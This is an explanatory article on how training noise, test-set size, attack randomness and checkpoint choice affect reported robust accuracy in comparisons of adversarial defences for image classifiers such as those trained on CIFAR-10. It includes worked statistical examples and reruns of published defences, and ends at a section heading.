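# Training noise and few-seed results in comparisons of adversarial defences

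## Defences, robust accuracy and the sources of random error

An adversarial defence is a change to a machine-learning model's training, architecture or input processing that is meant to make the model harder to fool. Researchers test a defence by training some models with it and some without, attacking both groups, and comparing how often the models still answer correctly. But neural network training is random at many points, so two networks trained with the same recipe end up with different weights, make different mistakes and sometimes differ in how well they resist attack. This variation is called training noise. Researchers often train only a few copies of each model and report gains of one to five percentage points. Training noise alone produces differences that large in some settings, but only a fraction of a point in others.

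### An image classifier under attack

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, among them cats, ships and trucks. It has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, each 32 by 32 pixels. A network trained on these images may classify a photograph of a cat correctly but put a slightly altered copy in another class, even though a person would still plainly see a cat. The altered copy is called an adversarial example. Larger systems have the same weakness. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, mentions stop signs that vision systems misclassified as speed limit signs.

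The perturbation budget ε limits how much an attacker may change an image. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for an original image x as an image z that the network misclassifies and that lies within distance ε of x. The most common distance measure is the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the usual budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, so the attacker may raise or lower every value in the image by up to 8. A robustness figure means little without its budget. One model that Croce and Hein attacked classified 48% of images correctly at ε = 4/255 and 10% at ε = 8/255.

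The standard way to search for an adversarial example is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts from a random point within the budget. It computes how the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is) would change with each colour value. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls back any value that has left the budget. It repeats this update, typically 10 to 100 times.

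Adversarial training, one of the strongest known defences, turns the attack into a teaching method. At each step of training the software attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the attacked images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write the goal as

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

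where θ stands for the weights, δ for a perturbation within the budget, yᵢ for the correct class of image xᵢ, and ℓ for the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's.

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing that exactly is intractable for networks of any useful size, so researchers report the share that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Here, "robust accuracy" means this reported share. Images that the model misclassifies without any attack also count as failures. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, explains that the reported figure is an upper bound on the ideal one, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. Certified robustness gives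 a lower bound, the share of inputs for which a verifier proves that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the answer. Researchers working on language models more often report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which an attack produces the unwanted output, so a lower figure is better for the defender.

The upper bound can be very loose. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack, which counts the model as failing on an image if any of the four succeeds. They ran it on 49 published models, and for 13 of them robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure. This kind of error is bias, not noise. It recurs every time someone repeats the weak attack, so more training runs or test images will not reveal it.

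### What a seed fixes

A run is one complete training of one model. Before it starts, the programmer sets a seed, a number that initialises the software's random number generator. The same seed gives the same sequence of random numbers. These numbers determine the initial weights, the order of the training images, and the random crops and flips that vary each image between passes. In adversarial training, they also determine where each attack starts.

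Training twice with the same seed does not always give the same network. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation of a widely used deep-learning library, results can differ between software releases and between types of processor even when the seeds are identical. Some operations also vary between runs on a single machine. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many threads, and the partial sums can arrive in a different order each time. The order can change the result because the computer rounds after each addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The software may also time several algorithms for the same operation and use the fastest, which can differ from one run to the next. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*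 (2020) describes GPU computation as an extra source of randomness in another popular library, present even when the initial weights and the order of the data are the same.

Rounding differences in GPU operations, which no seed controls, can cause nearly as much variation as all sources of randomness together. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small CIFAR-10 network 100 times for each source of randomness, varying that source and holding the others fixed. The standard deviation of accuracy on unattacked images was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, and 0.22 when only the GPU's low-level operations varied. It was 0.26 when all sources varied together. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) also found that the weights of otherwise identical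 GPU runs diverged within 100 steps and that the finished networks gave noticeably different predictions.

A more recent experiment, reported in *The FID Lottery* (2026), points the other way. It studied networks that generate images, scored by how closely their output resembles real pictures. One such network was retrained 24 times with a fixed seed, so that only numerical noise varied between runs. The intended random draws, rather than this noise, drove the differences between seeds. The two results need not conflict, since the networks, tasks and scores differ, and how far a rounding error grows may depend on all of them. Either way, fixing the seed in a comparison of defences at best makes one draw repeatable, and cannot show whether that draw was lucky.

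### Four sources of error in one score

Suppose a paper credits a defended classifier with a robust accuracy of 52%. Chance could have moved that figure through the training run, the finite test set, the randomness of the attack, or the choice of checkpoint (a copy of the network saved at some point during training). A simple model covers the training run and the test set:

score = method mean + run effect + test-set error.

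The method mean is the average robust accuracy a training recipe would reach over unlimited runs and test images. The run effect is the difference between a particular network's robust accuracy on unlimited test images and the method mean. The test-set error is the error in that network's measured robust accuracy due to the particular test images used.

The choice of test images adds random error to measured robust accuracy. If a network's true robust accuracy is p, it classifies each randomly drawn test image correctly under attack with probability p. With n images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1−p)/n). This is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 images, 1.6 points for 1,000 and 5 points for 100. A two-point gain measured on 100 images could therefore easily be due to the choice of images.

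The formula applies to a single network's score. When two networks are tested on the same images, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and this shared part of the error cancels when the scores are subtracted. The remaining error depends on the images that only one of the networks gets right. If those make up a tenth of 10,000 images and the two networks are about equally accurate, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1/10,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. It would be 0.7 points if each network had a separate test set of the same size.

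Experimenters usually measure training noise as the standard deviation of scores across runs that differ only by chance. On a fixed test set, this figure combines the run effect with test-set error, because each network also happens to do better or worse on those particular images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated the two by training a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times. Accuracy on the 10,000 unattacked test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, but Jordan estimated that it would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of such images. Consistent with this estimate, the quarter of runs that scored best on one half of the test set did just 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

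That is a strong result for ordinary accuracy, but further evidence is needed before applying it to robust accuracy. Jordan found two exceptions. The run effect was large when training was unstable, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points when the language model BERT-Large was fine-tuned on a small task. It also grew when the test data differed in kind from the training data. For networks trained on photographs, the standard deviation was 0.26 points on sketches and 0.03 on ordinary photographs. Attacked images differ from ordinary photographs, and adversarial training is sometimes unstable, so the run effect has to be measured in each setting.

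Testing on more images reduces the test-set error but not the run effect, which averages out only over more runs. Suppose the run effect has a standard deviation of 1 point. With 10,000 test images and p = 0.5, the total uncertainty in one network's score is √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.1 points. A million images would reduce it to 1.0, and adding more would not reduce it further. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns against counting many observations from a single run as independent repeats, a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication. One network tested on 10,000 images is still a single run. In the 2021 edition of RobustBench, the two best CIFAR-10 entries scored 66.56% and 65.87%. Each was a single trained network, so testing them on more images could not show whether the two recipes would finish in the same order if someone trained them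 again.

The attack adds random error because PGD starts from a random point and one of the four attacks in AutoAttack searches at random. A second attack on the same network can therefore give a slightly different score. The difference is negligible for networks that always give the same answer to the same input. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on a CIFAR-10 model and obtained 62.82% with a standard deviation of 0.016 points. The binomial formula gives that score a standard error of 0.48 points, about 30 times as large. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, likewise found deviations of only 0.01 to 0.02 points across repeats of their attacks. The difference can be much larger for defences that are themselves random. Croce and Hein measured a standard deviation of 0.85 points over five evaluations of one such defence on 1,000 images.

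Robust accuracy can rise and then fall during adversarial training, so the score depends on which checkpoint, or saved copy of the network, the researchers test. In one CIFAR-10 run by Rice and colleagues, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% and had dropped to 48.6% by the end. Most of that drop is systematic, and they call it robust overfitting. But scores also fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints. When Rice and colleagues added a large set of extra images with machine-made labels, robust accuracy over the last five passes through the data averaged 52.9%, with a spread of 4.3 points.

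Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on the test set turns such fluctuations into an apparent gain. Choosing it on separate images avoids this. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images for this purpose, and the checkpoint they selected reached 53.1% on the test set, 0.2 points below the best checkpoint in hindsight. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last is a far worse error, and can change the difference between them by 8 points.

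These sizes are hard to compare when one paper reports a standard deviation and another reports a standard error. The standard deviation describes how much single runs differ, and it does not shrink as runs are added. The standard error describes how precisely the average is known, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. Suppose five runs score 49.0, 49.5, 50.0, 50.5 and 51.0%. The average is 50.0%, the standard deviation is 0.8 points and the standard error is 0.35 points. A paper could print either one after a "±" sign, and the standard error would make the method look more than twice as steady.

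The other convention is the unit used to report a change. A rise from 50% to 52% is a gain of 2 percentage points but of 4 per cent. The two figures differ more for errors that are already rare. In Jordan's experiment, average accuracy was 94.42%, and a run with a lucky seed reached just over 95%, which is about 0.6 points higher but means more than 10 per cent fewer mistakes.

### Three readings of a gain

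A paper reports that a defence raised robust accuracy from 50% to 52%, and its authors explain why the defence should work. Krishnamachari observes that a bare improvement of this sort fits a genuine win, a fortunate seed or an artefact of the experiment. For defences, the possibilities come to these:

- The gain is chance. The two recipes have the same method mean, and the defended networks drew better run effects, kinder test images or a luckier checkpoint.
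- The gain is real and the proposed mechanism produces it.
- The gain is real but has another cause. Something that came along with the defence, such as a different learning rate, longer training or an earlier stop, did the work.

Rice and colleagues documented a real gain that came from something other than the new training method. TRADES had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which researchers took for a substantial advance over plain adversarial training. That figure came from an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. With the same architecture, attack and early stopping, plain adversarial training reached 57.7%. The advantage of TRADES over the older results was far larger than ordinary seed noise, but early stopping was enough to account for it. Similarly, a defence that merely obstructs a weak attack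 gets a higher score that is repeatable but does not come from greater robustness.

Repeating the runs can show whether the two-point gain is due to chance, provided there are enough runs for a gain of that size. It cannot show whether the proposed mechanism or something else caused the gain, because either would produce it again in repeated runs. To distinguish these causes, an experimenter has to give the baseline everything the defended model received except the mechanism, or run a negative control, which tests the defence in a setting where its mechanism cannot operate. If the gain also appears in the negative control, the mechanism did not produce it.

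## Why the same recipe yields networks of different robustness

A run effect arises because an over-parameterised network can fit its training data with many different sets of weights, and chance helps decide which set a run reaches. Two runs can produce networks that do equally well on ordinary test images but place the decision boundary differently. This boundary is the surface in input space where the predicted class changes. The closer it is to the images, the smaller the change an attacker needs to push an image across it.

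### Many networks fit the same data

A model with two weights can show the effect. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs "cat" if the result is positive and "ship" if it is negative. In the training data, every cat is (1, 1) with a target output of +1, and every ship is (−1, −1) with a target output of −1. Any two weights that sum to 1 fit these data perfectly. Because the two inputs are always equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them keeps its random starting value. Weights that start at (0.2, 0) end at (0.6, 0.4), while weights that start at (1.5, −1.5) end at (2, −1).

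The two finished models give identical outputs whenever x₁ = x₂, so they get the same score on any test set that resembles the training data. If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.5, the first model's output for a cat can fall from 1 to at most 1 − 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5, and the answer is still right. The second model's output can fall to 1 − 0.5 × (2 + 1) = −0.5, which makes the answer wrong. The first run therefore has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second has 0%.

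D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the same source. They also analysed a simplified two-layer neural network in which the first layer keeps its random initial weights and only the second is trained. When the network and the dataset are both very large, two networks with different random first layers have the same error on ordinary inputs. But a small shift of the inputs, designed to harm one of the networks, roughly tripled that network's error and barely affected the other's.

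Each network in the analysis has its own weak direction, but this is weaker evidence of noise in robust accuracy than it may seem. Researchers usually attack each network separately, so two networks with different weak directions can have the same robust accuracy. The difference would matter if they made adversarial examples on one network and reused them on the others.

In the two-weight model, only the starting weights affect which network training produces, but in a real network almost any disturbance can change the result. Jordan trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks from the same seed, after multiplying one randomly chosen weight in one network of each pair by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds.

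Language models show a similar pattern. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a 300-million-parameter model for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, the combined standard deviation would have been about 0.0105. Five runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a third, so these figures are weak evidence on their own, but they agree with Summers and Dinneen's results on images.

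### How a small shift in distance changes robust accuracy

The distance from an input to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change that alters the network's answer. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, estimate this distance by attacking each input with a growing budget and recording the first budget at which the attack succeeds. Like a reported robust accuracy, the estimate is an upper bound.

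Let d be this distance for a correctly classified input. For a misclassified input, let d be minus the distance to the nearest input that the network would classify correctly. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on unattacked images, depends only on which side of the boundary an input lies. Robust accuracy depends on whether the input is more than ε away from it:

clean accuracy = P(d > 0)

robust accuracy = P(d > ε).

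Suppose a second run of the same recipe puts every input further from the boundary by a small amount δ. The inputs whose distance was between ε − δ and ε now withstand the attack. Their share is roughly the width of that interval times the density of inputs there:

change in robust accuracy ≈ f(ε) · δ,

where f(ε) is the share of inputs per unit of distance at ε. By the same reasoning, clean accuracy changes by about f(0) · δ. Robust accuracy is therefore the more sensitive of the two whenever more inputs lie near distance ε than near the boundary itself.

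Suppose the distances follow a bell curve centred on 8/255, so that robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 is exactly 50%. If a second run adds 0.2/255, a fifth of one colour level, to every distance, robust accuracy rises by an amount that depends on how widely the distances are spread.

| Standard deviation of the distances | Clean accuracy | Change in clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
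|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 97.7% | +0.3 points | 50% | +2.0 points |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | +0.6 points | 50% | +1.0 point |

The shift changes robust accuracy more than seven times as much as clean accuracy with the narrower spread, but less than twice as much with the wider spread. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, so adversarially trained networks tend to resemble the second row more than the first. The sensitivity of robust accuracy to chance depends on how many inputs lie near the budget, so it is not always high.

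f(ε) is the slope of the curve that plots robust accuracy against the budget, so a reader can estimate it from published results. The model that Croce and Hein attacked at two budgets lost 38 points between 4/255 and 8/255, an average of 9.5 points for each 1/255. For that model, a shift of 0.2/255 would change robust accuracy by nearly 2 points. The curve was far steeper for the ten verified digit classifiers in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026). Their average certified robustness fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001.

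The derivation assumes that all distances move together. If a new run moves some images away from the boundary and others towards it, the gains and losses largely cancel. Jordan proved that, across runs, the variance of a network's true error rate equals the average covariance between its errors on two randomly drawn images. So the run effect is large only if a network that does better than usual on one image also tends to do better on others.

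### Repeated runs on ordinary images

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, for 30 seconds per run. Clean accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. In 500 longer runs, it averaged 90.70% with a standard deviation of 0.20 points, and the spread stopped narrowing once accuracy had levelled off.

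Picard also fine-tuned three pretrained networks, with 50 seeds each, on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The standard deviations were about 0.1 points, and the best and worst seeds differed by up to 0.46 points. These runs probably understate the noise, since all the runs of a given network started from the same pretrained weights.

The range of 1.82 points on CIFAR-10 mostly reflects the number of runs. Ten thousand draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.23 typically span about 1.8 points. Comparing two equally good methods with one network each is much less noisy than this range suggests, because the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.23, or about 0.33 points.

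Picard worried mainly that selection could let lucky runs reach publication more often than unlucky ones. Researchers who adjust a method many times also try many random draws, even if they aren't looking for a good seed. Major computer vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and reviewers are more likely to accept those with the best scores.

Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, but he scored every run on the same test images, so he could not tell a better network from one that happened to suit those images. Jordan separated the two possibilities by comparing results on two halves of the test set. The best of the 60,000 networks on the first half was no better than average on the second.

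Errors on different images are also nearly independent across runs. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of Jordan's networks and another by 60.7%. If the two successes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Only five of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images departed from independence by more than 2 percentage points. In terms of the derivation above, a new run changes which images the network gets wrong without shifting them all towards right or wrong together.

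Jordan also explained why scores vary so much on a finite test set. The explanation relies on a form of calibration: among images that 30 to 40% of runs label "cat", for example, 30 to 40% really are cats. For a two-class problem with this property and a negligible run effect, the variance of the score across runs is about the average error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test images. With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.22 points, close to what Picard measured. Picard's task had ten classes, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it suggests that most or all of his spread was test-set error. The formula does not carry over directly to robust accuracy, because an attacker chooses images to make the network wrong, and the calibration may not hold for those images.

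The reassuring result also depends on finishing the training. After only four passes through the data, the standard deviation of Jordan's test scores was 0.56 points, and an estimated 0.52 of that came from the run effect, the real difference between networks. After 64 passes the run effect had almost disappeared. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) reports 10,000 runs per setting of a much faster recipe. Those networks trained for at most 20 passes, yet the variance of the run effect was at least five times smaller than the variance of the test scores. How close training comes to convergence seems to matter more than the number of passes.

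A higher learning rate can make the run effect reappear. When Jordan doubled the rate from its best value, the standard deviation of test scores rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance of the run effect grew fivefold. A defence that alters the learning rate or slows convergence may therefore change the noise as well as the average, so experimenters cannot assume that the defended networks have the same spread as the baseline.

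### Repeated runs on stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues asked whether networks that are equally accurate on ordinary images are also equally accurate on harder ones. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from a single checkpoint that Google researchers had trained on about 300 million images. They tested both groups on corrupted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy and the between-run standard deviation, in percentage points.

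| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The spread in accuracy among ResNet-50 networks was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on unaltered ones. The limited number of test images cannot explain this, because with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images the binomial standard error at 19.7% accuracy is only about 0.2 points. Accuracy on unaltered images also did not help to identify the better networks, since its correlation with accuracy on the corrupted images was too weak to distinguish from zero.

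These findings agree with Jordan's where the measurements overlap. D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread in their scores with the spread that would arise if errors fell at random among the networks. For ResNet-50, the observed spread was consistent with random errors on unaltered ImageNet images but clearly larger on ObjectNet. Jordan, using 1,000 copies of a smaller network, estimated a run effect of 0.18 points on ObjectNet, about five times the figure for ordinary ImageNet images.

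Jordan's reassurance therefore applies to accuracy on new images that resemble the training data, provided training is stable and close to convergence, while the warning from D'Amour and colleagues applies to inputs that differ from the training data in ways the training never tested. A seed that does well on one kind of unfamiliar input won't necessarily do well on another. Across Jordan's 1,000 networks, accuracy on sketches was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy on ObjectNet, so an average over several stress tests may vary less between seeds than any one of them.

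Neither experiment measured accuracy under attack, and which result is the better guide to it probably depends on how the networks were trained. Ordinary training includes no attacked images, so nothing in it favours a boundary far from the data, and testing these networks under attack resembles a stress test. Le and Cao's digit classifiers, which were trained without attacks, fit this account. Seeds that did well on one half of the test inputs also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.966. Adversarial training does include attacked images, so if it is stable and the test attack resembles the training attack, Jordan's result should be the better guide and the run effect should be small.

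### Perturbation size and network width

More parameters give a network more ways to fit the data, which could make runs differ more. But a wider network also combines more internal features, so random differences in individual features may average out. Published measurements do not consistently show whether larger networks vary more or less between runs.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021) provide the most direct evidence on adversarial training in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*. They split the training images in two, trained a network on each half, and measured how much the networks' predicted class probabilities differed on the same test image. Variance is the average squared spread of these predictions, and bias, in their usage, is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of many such networks.

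Yu and colleagues first varied the perturbation size used in training (the training budget). As the budget on CIFAR-10 grew from 0 to 20/255, variance on unattacked test images rose and then fell, while bias rose throughout and made up most of the error. Variance peaked near the smallest budget at which the network could no longer fit nearly all the attacked training images. The same pattern appeared on two other image datasets. On strongly attacked images, variance instead fell steadily as the training budget grew.

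To test width, they held the budget at 8/255 and trained a 28-layer network at width factors from 1 to 20. Variance increased until the width factor reached 4, where the network first became able to fit the attacked training images, and changed little after that. This is closer to a plateau than to the paper's introduction, which describes greater width as reducing variance.

This variance differs from the between-run standard deviation of robust accuracy because it includes the effect of training on different images and measures variation in predictions rather than scores. Networks with similar scores can make very different predictions. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, pairs of ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet images, although the networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. The plateau in Yu and colleagues' results therefore suggests,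 but does not establish, that the noise in robust accuracy also levels off.

More recent work on other kinds of model shows no sign that noise declines with size. *The FID Lottery* compared image generators of four sizes, with ten training seeds each. At the end of training, the between-run standard deviation was 0.74% of the average score for the smallest size, 1.24% for the next, 1.72% for the third and 1.42% for the largest. Ten seeds give a standard deviation only to within about 25%, so the order of the three larger sizes is unreliable.

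Evidence from language models is harder to interpret. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the standard error of the validation loss falls as models grow, but that error reflects the uncertainty from using a finite set of validation texts. The researchers measured the effect of the seed at only one size, with five runs of a 50-million-parameter model, and found a standard deviation of 0.0027. The 300-million-parameter model mentioned earlier had a standard deviation of 0.0082, but it trained on 200 million tokens (short pieces of text) and the smaller model on 6 billion, so comparing them can't separate the effect of size from that of training data.

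In one case the larger model was clearly noisier. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Large and the smaller BERT-Base on the same task, and estimated that the run effect for BERT-Base was only a tenth as large. But the instability of BERT-Large's fine-tuning is a more likely cause of this difference than the number of parameters alone.

There is unlikely to be a general rule for how width affects the noise in robust accuracy, because width can affect both factors in the distance formula. If δ varies from run to run, the noise is roughly f(ε) times the standard deviation of δ. Von Berg and colleagues found that the average distance to the boundary rose with width before levelling off. In the first row of the numerical example, moving the centre of the distances from 8/255 to 12/255 would cut the effect of the same 0.2/255 shift from 2.0 points to about 1.2. The wider network's scores would then be steadier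 only because fewer images lay near the budget, and in a test at ε = 12/255 the same shift would again change robust accuracy by 2 points.

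## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10: small seed noise, large effects of settings

When adversarial training is stable and the test attack resembles the training attack, runs of the same recipe should differ little in robustness. In published reruns on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation between runs is about 0.2 points or less, so a gain of one or two points in this setting is unlikely to be due to chance. But settings shared by all runs of a recipe, such as when training stops or the strength of weight decay, can change robust accuracy by five points or more, and repeating the runs does not reveal their effect.

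The reruns all used training attacks of two or more steps. Single-step training, which can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness, is far noisier.

### Reruns of two defences

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) proposed ADR, a defence against robust overfitting, in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*. In plain adversarial training, the target output for a photograph of a cat is 100% cat, even after an attack has altered the image. Wu and colleagues argue that such targets make networks overconfident, whereas robust networks tend to be unsure when they are wrong. ADR therefore softens the targets by mixing in the predicted probabilities of a copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the original's. The copy's share grows during training, but the correct class always keeps the highest probability.

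Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, five times with each method. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under a 100-step PGD attack.

| Run | Plain adversarial training | With ADR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.80 | 55.13 |
| 2 | 52.28 | 54.88 |
| 3 | 52.74 | 54.92 |
| 4 | 52.55 | 54.91 |
| 5 | 52.63 | 54.73 |
| Average | 52.60 | 54.91 |

The paper gives standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.13 points, which come from dividing the summed squared deviations by the number of runs. Dividing by one less than the number of runs, the usual way to estimate a spread from a sample, gives 0.20 and 0.14. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

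√(0.20²/5 + 0.14²/5) ≈ 0.11 points.

The t value is the difference divided by its standard error, here 2.31/0.11, or about 21. If the two methods were equally good, two groups of five runs would give a t value beyond ±2.3 only about 5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 2.1 to 2.6 points. A gain of 0.2 points with the same spread would have a t value of 1.8, so ten runs would not have been enough to distinguish it from chance.

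The worst ADR run beat the best plain run by 1.93 points, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the scores being normally distributed. Of the 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five, only one puts the five highest in the ADR group. Even a single run of each method would have been fairly reliable, because the gain is nine times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs, which is about 0.25 points.

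Wu and colleagues also conclude that ADR is more stable, because its robust accuracy varied less. The results don't support that conclusion, because the variance was only about twice as high for plain training as for ADR. With five runs per method, the ratio would have to reach nearly 10 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Clean accuracy varied more under ADR. By the paper's calculation, its standard deviation was 0.18 points for ADR and 0.08 for plain training.

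The size of the gain depends on the attack. In the paper's main comparison, which uses AutoAttack and one network per method, ADR raised robust accuracy by 1.57 points, from 48.81% to 50.38%. The clean accuracies of those two networks match run 1 exactly, so they are probably the networks from run 1, which happened to score highest in both groups. Seed noise therefore raised both scores, and its effect cancelled out in the difference. Comparing ADR's best run with an average plain run would have added about 0.2 points to the gain.

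A second set of reruns comes from work on data augmentation, which means altering training images to add variety. Light changes such as crops and flips help adversarial training, but heavier changes to colour and contrast usually hurt it. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) proposed a defence called DAJAT to avoid this harm in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*. DAJAT trains the network on lightly and heavily altered copies of each image together. Each kind of copy has its own batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, so the heavily altered images do not distort the settings used at test time.

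Addepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 three times with DAJAT and three times with ACAT, the same scheme without the heavy alterations. ACAT averaged 50.07% with a standard deviation of 0.06 points, and DAJAT averaged 51.45% with a standard deviation of 0.07. The difference of 1.39 points has a standard error of about 0.06 and a t value of about 25.

The true spread is probably larger than 0.07 points. If two runs make independent errors, their scores on 10,000 images can be that close only if the runs disagree on about 1% of the images. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks trained with different seeds disagree on about 5% of unattacked images, and attacks push many more images close to the decision boundary. With only three runs per method, the results are also compatible with a true standard deviation of nearly 0.2 points. For Wu and colleagues' plain runs, disagreement on 8% of images would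 account for the whole 0.20 points even if no seed produced a more robust network than another, so lasting differences in robustness between seeds may be smaller than that.

### The choice of checkpoint

Robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues documented in 2020, changes results far more than the seed does. In their main experiment, robust test accuracy began to fall soon after the first learning-rate cut, halfway through training. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline, and they gave lower peak accuracy.

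They also tested whether other remedies for overfitting could replace early stopping. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 for a single run of each remedy at its best setting.

| Remedy | Average of last five passes | Best checkpoint on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the size of the weights (ℓ1) | 47.0 | 51.4 |
| Penalty on the squared weights (ℓ2) | 44.8 | 53.6 |
| Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image | 51.2 | 53.3 |
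| Mixup, which blends pairs of images | 50.9 | 53.7 |
| Extra images with machine-made labels | 52.9 | 59.8 |

Early stopping alone, with the checkpoint chosen on held-out images, reached 53.1%. At the end of training, cutout was 6.4 points ahead of the ℓ2 penalty, but at the best checkpoints it was 0.3 points behind. The differences between cutout, mixup and the ℓ2 penalty at their best checkpoints are too small for single runs to rank them. Only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping, and only when combined with it. The "±" figure beside each final score in the original table describes the last five passes of one run, not the spread between runs.

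ADR's gain also depends on the checkpoint. Under AutoAttack, it was 1.57 points at the best checkpoints but grew to 3.99 by the end of training, because plain training lost 5.6 points to robust overfitting and ADR lost only 3.2. Both figures are valid, but the smaller one applies to anyone who would stop early anyway.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score adds a smaller error. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true robust accuracy of 53%, and their measured scores vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the researchers would report about 53.6%. The extra 0.6 points arise because the chosen checkpoint happens to fit those test images well, and would disappear on new images.

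Most of this inflation cancels if the researchers choose the baseline's checkpoint in the same way. If they report the baseline's last checkpoint instead, a defence that has no effect appears 0.6 points better. More seeds would not remove this gap, because selection inflates the defence's score in every run. The inflation also grows with the number of candidates, so it is larger for a defence whose designers compared many settings on the test images.

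In practice, neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other and some really are better than others, so the inflation may be smaller. Rice and colleagues lost only 0.2 points when they chose the checkpoint using held-out images instead of the test set. They concluded that selecting on the test set had not caused much overfitting to it, but still urged researchers to use separate validation images.

### Weight decay and other defaults

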